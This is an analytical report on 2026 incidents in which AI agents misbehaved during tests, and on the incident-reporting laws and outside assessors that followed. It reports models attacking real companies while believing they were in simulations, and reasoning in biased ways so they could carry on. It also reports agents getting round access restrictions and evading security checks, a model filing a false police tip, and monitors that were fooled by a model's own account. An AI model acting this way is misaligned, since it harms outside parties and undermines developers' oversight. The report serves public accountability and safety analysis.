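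Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident on 9 September, along with the results of a much larger search. The search covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity".

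The search found all four again, which is reassuring, but four is a small number. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find four out of four about one time in 16. These four may also have been easier to find than most, since Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The first scan would also have discarded any transcript in which the signs of internet access were unusual, before Claude could read it.

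Claude's judgement is another possible weakness. Anthropic tested some new monitors of models' written reasoning on the transcripts of the first three incidents. The monitors missed the PyPI incident because they accepted Mythos 5's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. The large search caught the incident, so it was evidently less prone to this error. But a transcript is partly the model's own account of events, and a reviewer who trusts that account can miss an incident, just as a biosafety officer can miss an exposure by trusting a laboratory log that says "no exposure" without checking further.

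A company that has kept its transcripts still has a great advantage over a laboratory, because it can read exactly what happened. Investigators in Beijing in 2004 could test staff for antibodies, but they could not go back and watch what had happened in the electron microscope room. Anthropic could read what its model had done in January, command by command, and search again when it realised the first search had been too narrow.

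Searching records on this scale is also expensive. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could do it, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it. A developer that never searches can therefore truthfully tell a regulator it has nothing to report, while one that searches thoroughly gets bad publicity and legal obligations.

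### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. On this account, the main problem was that somebody left a connection open and told the models it was closed. The models then believed, "arguably reasonably", that the companies they attacked were part of the exercise.

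By 31 August Anthropic also blamed the models' behaviour, and on 9 September it withdrew part of its first explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now described two faults, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model carry on) and recklessness (a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm).

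Most of the evidence for this came from rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts. When researchers edited the PyPI transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same responses from the outside systems, one at a time and without the preceding conversation. Those copies were much more likely to recognise the systems as real. An honest misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation if the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no task to finish.

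Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. The false instructions and the unlucky choice of name therefore probably contributed more to this incident than to the one at PyPI.

The new analysis also undermined July's most hopeful finding, that one research model had stopped on its own, which Anthropic had highlighted as a sign that newer models might behave better. When researchers reran that model, it continued the attack most of the time, so the original result may have been luck. In a simulated version of the PyPI test, however, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic was cautious about these figures because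 the newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

Anthropic's account of the damage also changed. In September, it wrote that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records at the company it attacked. In July, it had reported the extracted credentials and the database access but no deletion. Anthropic may have learned of the deletion only later, or may have left it out of a first report written within days. Anyone who recorded the incident from the July report alone would have underestimated its severity.

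The fourth incident seems less alarming. According to SecurityWeek, the model treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning, and raised the possibility that they belonged to somebody else in only 1%. Anthropic was less worried about this case because the model had repeatedly tried to abandon the task after finding that it could not reach its target. The test's design deserves some of the blame, since it gave the model no way to stop.

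Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. If misconfiguration was the only cause, a company can limit its search to tests that were accidentally online, but if the models are also reckless, it needs to check every task in which they can reach the internet, including those where access is intentional.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

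On 18 July, five days before the first review began, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test in which it had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that asks the public for information. Claude filled in and submitted a form on the site, indicating that it might know something about one of the murders.

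The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on Wednesday 7 October, and then found it in the site's records. In a statement, the department reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and told them to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. It also complained that Anthropic had taken months to inform it, according to Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026).

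The police heard about the tip 81 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic seems to have been unaware of it for most of that time. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*, writes that the company spotted the tip two months after it was sent, which would mean it took roughly two or three more weeks to notify the police. That is slow compared with July, when Anthropic took three days to notify the companies its models had attacked. A spam tip is much less urgent than a break-in, but Anthropic could have told the police in one telephone call.

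Anthropic published the case on 9 October with several others. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

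Anthropic attributed most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. That explanation doesn't fit the Philadelphia tip well, because nothing seems to have blocked the model there. It had been told to invent a task and do it, and apparently nobody had told it to leave real forms alone. Anthropic accepts that clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026).

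According to the same summary, the cases described in detail arose during ordinary work, such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms. In September, Anthropic had written that the faults behind the four break-ins were unlikely to appear in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The October cases show that Claude also ignored limits when its task had nothing to do with hacking, though they were much milder than the break-ins and so do not contradict Anthropic's statement outright.

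Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". This is right for the Philadelphia tip, but only because the website's spam filter blocked it. Otherwise, a detective might have spent days on it or contacted the victim's family. Anthropic also could not have known what became of the tip until the police looked for it. For the other cases, readers have to rely on Anthropic's judgement, because the company did not name the organisations and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. It had decent reasons, since the organisations had asked for this and their systems might still be vulnerable.

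Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can be sure of controlling its agents, Europa Press reported in *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). The pause in July covered only cybersecurity tests and would not have prevented the Philadelphia tip even if it had come earlier. Cutting off access makes tests less realistic, and a model may behave differently once it is online. The cutoff also does not cover employees' everyday use of Claude, although some of the October cases came from internal use.

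### Good faith, and control of the search

These incidents were missing from the public record mainly because they had gone undetected. No published evidence suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the break-ins before 23 July, although nearly everything known about them comes from Anthropic. The company also disclosed them soon after discovering them, which makes it unlikely that it had been concealing them.

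Anthropic has said that OpenAI's announcement prompted the review, and OpenAI made that announcement after Hugging Face caught an intruder. So a break-in by one of Anthropic's models in January became public because Hugging Face noticed an attack by OpenAI's models in July. The search that followed the two *Neisseria* deaths in 2000 likewise turned up older cases. Anthropic might have found its incidents eventually, as its monitoring improved, but the transcripts from January and April had already gone unread for months. This is a strong practical argument for publishing incidents, because other developers often don't know what to look for until somebody tells them.

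There is a good case that Anthropic acted in good faith. It searched without being asked, and it found break-ins that no outsider had linked to it and that the victims it reached had not noticed. If it had kept quiet, its role might well have stayed secret, so its July disclosure is better evidence of honesty than OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. Anthropic also published the transcript that worried it most, and corrected its first explanation in a way that made its models look worse.

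A sceptic can answer that openness also served Anthropic's interest. Once it had notified three companies, any of them could have gone to the press. The public was also bound to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, and Anthropic made the comparison itself in July, listing the ways its incidents differed from OpenAI's. Most of the differences flattered Anthropic, and the claim that its incidents were more like operational failures did not hold up in the closer analysis six weeks later.

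The more serious objection, whatever Anthropic's motives, is that the company itself decided which transcripts to search, what counted as a sign of trouble, how severe an incident had to be to be reported, and when to publish. Its own model did much of the reading. In September Anthropic said there were no other cases of similar severity, which didn't rule out any number of less severe ones, and a month later it published some. It also promised in September to set up a regular process with clear criteria for what it would report and when. That would help, but outsiders would still have to trust the company to apply the criteria properly.

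METR's investigation partly answers this objection. Its initial eight-week agreement let it read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who could share confidential information. OpenAI had limited METR to 18 days of activity. METR has since gained standing access to Anthropic, but a small team cannot reread 481 million transcripts, so it will depend partly on the company's searches to know where to look.

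Mythos 5's misbehaviour in the AISI tests became public through AISI, which had run the tests and published its own report on 4 August. Anthropic's assessment followed in October, alongside an independent one. Anthropic could disagree with AISI about what the behaviour meant, but it could not have kept the incident private by deciding it was too minor to mention.

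## What AI developers must report and what outside assessors may publish

No American law clearly required OpenAI or Anthropic to report what their agents did in 2026. California is the only state with rules on frontier AI incidents in force, and they mostly apply only after someone is hurt. Rules using the same definition of an incident take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules count more kinds of harm but may not cover a model that a company never puts on the market. Outside assessors now work inside both companies and can publish much of what they find, but they are there at the companies' invitation.

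### One definition in three states

SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July. All three laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four categories:

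- Somebody copies, alters or gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

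A catastrophic risk must meet the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and involve a model that helps create or release a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

Only the fourth category can apply before anybody gets hurt. If a foreign spy copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would have to report the theft under these laws only if it caused a death or injury.

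The deadlines and recipients differ. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) give developers much less time to report than California does.

| Law | In force | Deadline | Who receives the report | First annual summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | From 1 January 2027 |
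| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | By 1 January 2029 |

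If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws give the developer 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

A report can be brief. On California's form, a developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. A large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Illinois can impose up to $3 million for a repeated violation.

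### What stays confidential

All three states exempt the reports from their public records laws, so a journalist could not request them as Edward Hammond requested Texas A&M's accident records. The agencies may share the reports with other parts of government, but outsiders will have to rely on the annual summaries, which must be anonymised and aggregated and omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Because so few companies train frontier models, an official may struggle to describe an incident usefully without revealing which company it happened at.

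Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Officials could learn from these summaries about models the public has never heard of. But the summaries are confidential too, and California restricts access to staff with a specific need to know.

Legislators narrowed SB 53 to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm, removed independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, and took assessments of internal models out of the public disclosures. The first version of New York's bill was also broader and covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as JD Supra's *From Transparency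 to Oversight* describes it. Legislators in both states had therefore considered requiring developers to report some near misses, but adopted narrower rules.

California has not yet published an official count of the reports it received in 2026. If its first summary lists no reports, there may have been no critical safety incidents, developers may have missed one, or they may have decided that an event did not meet the definition. Readers will be unable to tell which unless the state also explains how the companies looked for incidents.

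### Europe, and models that never go on sale

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) quotes this definition and points out that it mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

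A voluntary code of practice sets the reporting deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI has signed the whole code, whose safety chapter has applied since August 2025. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the AI Office and national authorities, and the public does not see them.

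The duties under Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market, according to The Next Web. A developer that uses a model only to write its own code, and never sells access to it, can therefore argue that it has no duty under Article 55, even if the model breaks into another company and causes serious damage. Product law often works this way because it exists to protect buyers. This approach suits AI less well, since a company's most capable model is often one that only its staff can use.

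California's law covers a frontier model whether or not the developer releases it, but its thresholds for harm are much higher than the EU's. If an agent running on a released model destroyed $10 million worth of data and injured nobody, the developer would probably have to report it to the EU, but would have to report it in California only if the incident fell into the fourth category. If an unreleased model escaped its developer's control and injured one person, California would require a report and the EU might not.

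OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the Californian and the European requirements. In it, OpenAI writes that its risk processes cover models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. This wording leaves the company considerable room to decide which internal models to include.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

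### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach

Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so in California only the fourth category could apply. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined that category's elements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that it was unclear whether the law covered the breach.

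The first element is deception of the developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers in OpenAI's own test, which looks deceptive. But Arnold and Llerena note that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. Stronger evidence came in August, when METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies, though they made less effort to avoid humans. According to The Next Web, the agents also read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert in June. This makes it easier to argue that they subverted OpenAI's monitoring. A defence lawyer could still answer that evading a check is different from deceiving anyone.

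The behaviour must also fall outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking inside a sealed environment, not to test whether the agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met, and it seems the easiest element to establish.

The hardest element to establish is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the breach was a long way from an event that could kill dozens of people or cost $1 billion, and they note that most improvements in AI models raise the potential for harm to some degree. But there is a reasonable case that the breach did show such an increase. The law's list of catastrophic behaviour includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both on a small scale. OpenAI also found that its training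 had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, so the behaviour was probably not just a freak accident.

The argument for a duty to report is stronger on the facts known by the end of August than it was in July, but a company that preferred not to report would still have a reasonable defence. OpenAI may have filed a report anyway. California would keep such a report confidential, and OpenAI's public announcement does not show whether it also told the state.

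In Europe, whether OpenAI had to report the breach depends on what each model did. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and this looks like one. Article 55 may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the intrusion, but GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale. OpenAI could hardly have reported what Sol's agents did without mentioning the other agents, so this gap in coverage may have mattered less than if every agent had run on the unreleased model.

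### The German wiki and the Philadelphia tip

The wiki incident is a weaker case in California. No one was injured, so it too depends on the fourth category. The agents shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions, which could count as subverting its controls. But they did so on a public website, sometimes under names that included "OpenAI", which makes it hard to show that they were trying to deceive the company. The tasks involved looking things up and were not designed to elicit such behaviour. It also isn't clear that defacing a forgotten wiki increased the risk of a catastrophe.

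That last judgement looked different a month later, after other agents with a message board had broken into Hugging Face. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering the critical safety incident" to report it, but doesn't specify whose knowledge counts or what happens if an event's significance becomes clear only later. If the person on OpenAI's network who visited the wiki on 21 June had discovered a reportable incident, the deadline would have been 6 July, five days before agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, the period might have begun weeks later.

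OpenAI describes an internal procedure in which staff first decide whether an event is an AI safety incident and how severe it is, then analyse whether any law requires a report. If staff recorded the wiki posts as a research finding, they may never have done the legal analysis.

The Next Web argues that the wiki incident doesn't fit cleanly into any category in the European code, because it involved no security breach and no serious harm. OpenAI reasonably complained that the industry lacked a standard for such cases. It nevertheless sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki, either voluntarily or because it thought it might be required to. The Commission briefly confirmed receiving the report, a rare official acknowledgement that any of these incidents reached a regulator.

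The false tip that Claude submitted to the Philadelphia police is the easiest of the three cases. It hurt nobody, because a spam filter caught it. Claude misled the police, not Anthropic, and a bad tip about an old murder has no plausible connection with a catastrophe. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also one of Anthropic's smaller ones and may have been trained with too little computing power to count as a frontier model. If so, SB 53 would encourage but not require Anthropic to report incidents involving it, even grave ones. The European definition wouldn't cover the tip either, since no serious harm resulted.

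None of the three laws requires a developer to tell the person or organisation its model affected, except when the developer must report an imminent danger to the police or a similar authority. The wiki moderator and the Philadelphia detectives would have had no right to an explanation under SB 53, even if the incidents had been reportable.

### Duties that begin with harm or discovery

Arnold and Llerena object that a duty to report only after harm has occurred gives officials the least information when it would be most useful. By the time an AI system has killed somebody, the government will usually have heard about it from hospitals, police or the press. Arnold and Llerena also criticise the fourth category, because somebody has to investigate before a developer can know whether an agent was deceptive or whether its behaviour raised the risk of a catastrophe. The law therefore expects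 developers to have answers before they report, although the purpose of a report is to let officials start asking questions. American biosafety rules have gaps, but they do require some laboratories to report a single potential exposure.

A reporting duty that begins when a company discovers an incident can reward the company for not looking. Suppose two developers each have 20 reportable incidents in their logs. One reads all its logs and reports 20. The other reads a random 5% and would find one on average. A regulator who compared the totals would conclude that the less careful company was much safer. New York's wording is slightly better than California's because a developer that has the facts cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its conclusion that an incident occurred, but it does not address developers that never collect the facts.

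The quarterly summaries of internal risk have a similar weakness. The laws require a summary of "any assessment", and the California committee noted that SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular standards for how developers assess risk. A developer must follow its own published framework, so it can't abandon assessments it has promised to make, but it can promise fairly little. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum requirements, companies have an incentive to do the assessment badly or skip it.

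Better software would not entirely solve the problem. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many of those were presumably ordinary technical failures, so the figure may not apply to misaligned agents. But it suggests that a regulator who wants to know about incidents should care whether employees and outsiders can easily report what they see.

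Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report what is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures. They would also let officials demand details. One question they suggest is whether the developer had seen similar incidents before. California's form doesn't include this question. If it had, and OpenAI had filed a report on Hugging Face in July, the company would have had to mention the wiki, withhold it from a regulator, or show that the staff preparing the report didn't know about it.

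### Cost, secrecy and too many reports

Industry groups opposed SB 53 even after legislators had weakened it. A developer can write a report of a date and a few paragraphs in an afternoon, so the cost of writing one is a poor reason to oppose the law. Searching for incidents on the scale of Anthropic's review costs much more. The state laws already put heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and a minimum standard for keeping and searching logs could use the same revenue threshold.

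Developers also have good reason to worry about confidentiality, since a state agency could leak a detailed report or suffer a breach. That is a strong reason to protect reports, but it does little to justify not making them, because existing laws already keep them from the public. A report still takes a developer effort to produce, and it protects nobody if it sits unread in a state emergency office. Arnold and Llerena think some states have gone too far with confidentiality and made it difficult to share assessments of internal models even with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security.

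The most serious practical objection is that models cheat on tests so often that officials could receive too many trivial reports. Sidhu and colleagues point out that large numbers of automated alerts already burden the people who check them, and a regulator with a small staff would face the same problem.

Arnold and Llerena answer that different events need different kinds of report. A developer may need to tell the police about a few emergencies immediately. It could report most other events either in a short notice, with details to follow once it has contained the problem, or in a periodic report that combines many cases. Under such a scheme, OpenAI might have notified a regulator of the wiki in two sentences in June, while Anthropic could have telephoned the police about the Philadelphia tip and listed it in a quarterly table. Officials would still have to decide which events need which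 kind of report, and would probably get it wrong at first.

This is one reason to let an agency adjust the rules. New York gives its new office power to make regulations, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Each year, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions that determine which models and developers the state's law covers, but no others. Changing the definition of a critical safety incident would take a new act of the legislature. Congress could also override all three states' laws, as the White House urged in March 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's law when Illinois's passed in July.

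### What the assessors may publish

Outsiders with access to a company's records can reveal incidents that no law requires the company to report. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

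Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily work, but METR is there by agreement, while a bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot send the examiner away. On the other hand, METR can tell the public what it learns, whereas bank examiners generally keep their findings confidential.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. The assessors publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

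The scope of an assessment may matter more than the redactions. METR's study of the Hugging Face breach missed the wiki because of the dates it covered, not because of any redaction. An assessor who studies a model's reasoning under the new agreements might likewise never see the security team's alerts. Delaying publication can be reasonable, for instance while another company repairs a flaw, but an assessor that hopes to be invited back will find it hard to refuse a request to wait. The value of OpenAI's arrangement will depend on how long such delays last and whether assessors can tell readers that OpenAI asked for one.

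Redaction raises a further problem when an incident's existence is itself confidential. If METR found an undisclosed break-in at Anthropic, a narrow redaction might remove the victim's name and the method of attack, but readers would still learn of the break-in. OpenAI's right to redact "confidential information" could be read to cover even the existence of an incident, since almost everything about an unpublished one is confidential.

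SB 53 lets any member of the public, including an assessor who disagrees with a company, report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office is required to review only developers' reports. The assessor would have little protection against retaliation, because the law's safeguards cover employees, and legislators removed contractors from them while the bill was before the Assembly. The assessor's contract might also restrict what the assessor can disclose.

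From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will be entitled to unredacted documents, and its fee may not depend on its conclusions. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer makes the redactions but must justify them. The audit examines whether a company follows its safety framework, including its procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. An auditor could therefore discover that a company never searches its logs for incidents, but would have no clear duty to search the logs itself.

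## What the laboratory and AI cases share and where they differ

Laboratory workers and AI company employees share two well-documented reasons for silence. The rules require them to report only some incidents, and speaking up may put their jobs at risk. Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Nobody has shown that a government hid an AI incident as the Soviet Union hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. AI companies can also benefit from alarming news about their products, and critics think this gives them a reason to exaggerate.

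### Seven pressures compared

The ratings below describe how strong the evidence is that each pressure affected disclosure. A weak rating can mean that the pressure had little effect or that its effects left no evidence.

| Pressure | Laboratories | AI companies | Where the parallel fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| State secrecy | Strong: Sverdlovsk | Weak: no known case | A company can't seize hospital records or censor the press |
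| Reputation | Moderate: the Taipei officer, according to news reports | Moderate: the German wiki, according to anonymous employees | An AI company can gain a reputation for candour |
| Money | Moderate: biosafety officers named loss of funding most often | Strong for the threat to OpenAI employees' equity, weak for its effect on any incident | A powerful-looking model may attract investors, while an accident rarely attracts grants |
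| Individual fear | Moderate: biosafety officers' accounts | Moderate: OpenAI's exit agreements and the disputed dismissals | AI researchers can change employers more easily than students can change supervisors |
| Legal liability | Moderate: a report from Texas A&M would have revealed a second violation | Weak: OpenAI told two members of Congress little while several states were investigating it | Laboratories risk penalties under specific safety rules, AI companies mostly under general law |
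| Competition | Weak: Texas A&M was bidding for a federal laboratory | Weak: companies cite trade secrets, but no known incident stayed hidden for that reason | One company's disclosure can prompt a rival to search |
| Weak duties to report | Strong: most near misses in American laboratories | Strong: no American law clearly covered the 2026 incidents | Some laboratories must report a single exposure |

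Governments may still affect what the public learns about AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). After that, a developer may hesitate to publish evidence of its next model's hacking skills. Military use is even harder to see. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked about the company's possible role in an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, and said he did not know how the military had used its model. If an AI system malfunctioned in a war, its developer might never find out, because the records would belong to a military with its own reasons for secrecy, as at Sverdlovsk.

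The evidence about money is second-hand for laboratories. OpenAI's contracts are direct proof of a financial threat, but not of its effect. Meta has also restricted criticism, and the Future of Life Institute criticises it for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

AI researchers should be more willing to report accidents than a graduate student who needs one professor's reference, because several rich companies compete to hire them. But the AI field is small. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) imagines outside evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's employees, do similar work for a fifth of the pay, and eventually apply for jobs there. An evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason to soften criticism, as does a young virologist whose future employers all know the head of the laboratory.

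Competition may sometimes spread disclosure from one company to another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once a few recruits had told them this was why. The events of July 2026 partly fit this account, since OpenAI's announcement of a break-in led Anthropic to search its transcripts. But OpenAI set its own targets for reporting only after outsiders had exposed the wiki, so embarrassment probably influenced that decision more than rivalry did.

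The two fields are most alike in their weak duties to report, especially for near misses. Even advocates of better reporting can define incidents in a way that excludes near misses. The World Internet Conference, for example, wants countries to share information about near misses but defines an AI incident as an event that leads to consequences such as injury, infringement of rights or loss of property.

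### What makes AI incidents easier or harder to find

AI agents leave evidence in stored logs, which let Anthropic find old incidents, and on other people's computers. An expert told CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* that what happens inside frontier AI companies "now clearly affects everyone outside of them". Outsiders therefore have both evidence and a reason to complain, but they have not reliably detected incidents. Of those affected in these cases, only Hugging Face both noticed an intruder and found a clue that led to the developer.

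Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it, and they don't need the developer's permission if the weights are public. A virologist can't as easily obtain another laboratory's most dangerous strain and repeat the experiment. But tests of a released model show how it tends to behave and don't provide a record of what it did inside the company.

The most capable models may also become less available for testing. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. Amodei has confirmed that Anthropic recently postponed releases. Holding back a dangerous model may well be right, but then fewer outsiders can discover what it does. Developers could reduce this problem by giving outside testers access before release.

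After a laboratory infection, a hospital usually has some records of its own, but when an AI agent misbehaves on its developer's own servers, the developer may hold all the evidence.

Even if a company keeps every log, it has too many for people to read. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged would need more than 70 years of full-time work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes a September Axios report, which said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, and that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". Many of these episodes may be trivial, but a person, or more likely an AI model, has to sort them to find the serious ones.

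A pathogen is easier to trace than an AI agent because its genes contain evidence of its ancestry. Researchers could still identify the closest relatives of the Sverdlovsk strain 37 years after the outbreak. An agent's web requests usually contain no comparable evidence of their origin and look like those of any other program on a rented server.

### Do AI companies exaggerate?

Some critics believe AI companies publicise alarming behaviour by their models because the publicity helps them. If so, the public record could overstate some dangers even while it omits many incidents.

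One possible benefit is attention from investors and customers. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that companies seeking enormous valuations need to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that a system capable of ending civilisation can surely handle office email. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the warnings may be sincere and the risks real. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues more harshly that stories of escaping agents generate press and impress investors. Brennan (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI warning dismissed by Trinity expert as ‘clever marketing trick’* that in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, an expert at Trinity College Dublin called an Anthropic warning a "clever marketing trick".

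Suspicion continued after the break-in. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, Wilkins (2026), in *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, wrote that gaps were appearing in the company's account. Hussain (2026), in *Who’s afraid of ‘rogue AI’?*, described a New York Post investigation in which industry insiders claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic had exaggerated their incidents to win rules that would keep out competitors. One of them, the entrepreneur Abhi Kumar, thought the Hugging Face case looked like a failure to secure a test environment.

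A company can also benefit from seeming honest. Amodei says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit and sometimes help it with customers and the media. A company that voluntarily publishes a frightening incident may therefore lose less than it appears to.

The third alleged benefit is favourable regulation. David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, has made this charge repeatedly. In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described AI in a post as a "real and mysterious creature" (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its strongest companies bend the rules to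 their own advantage.

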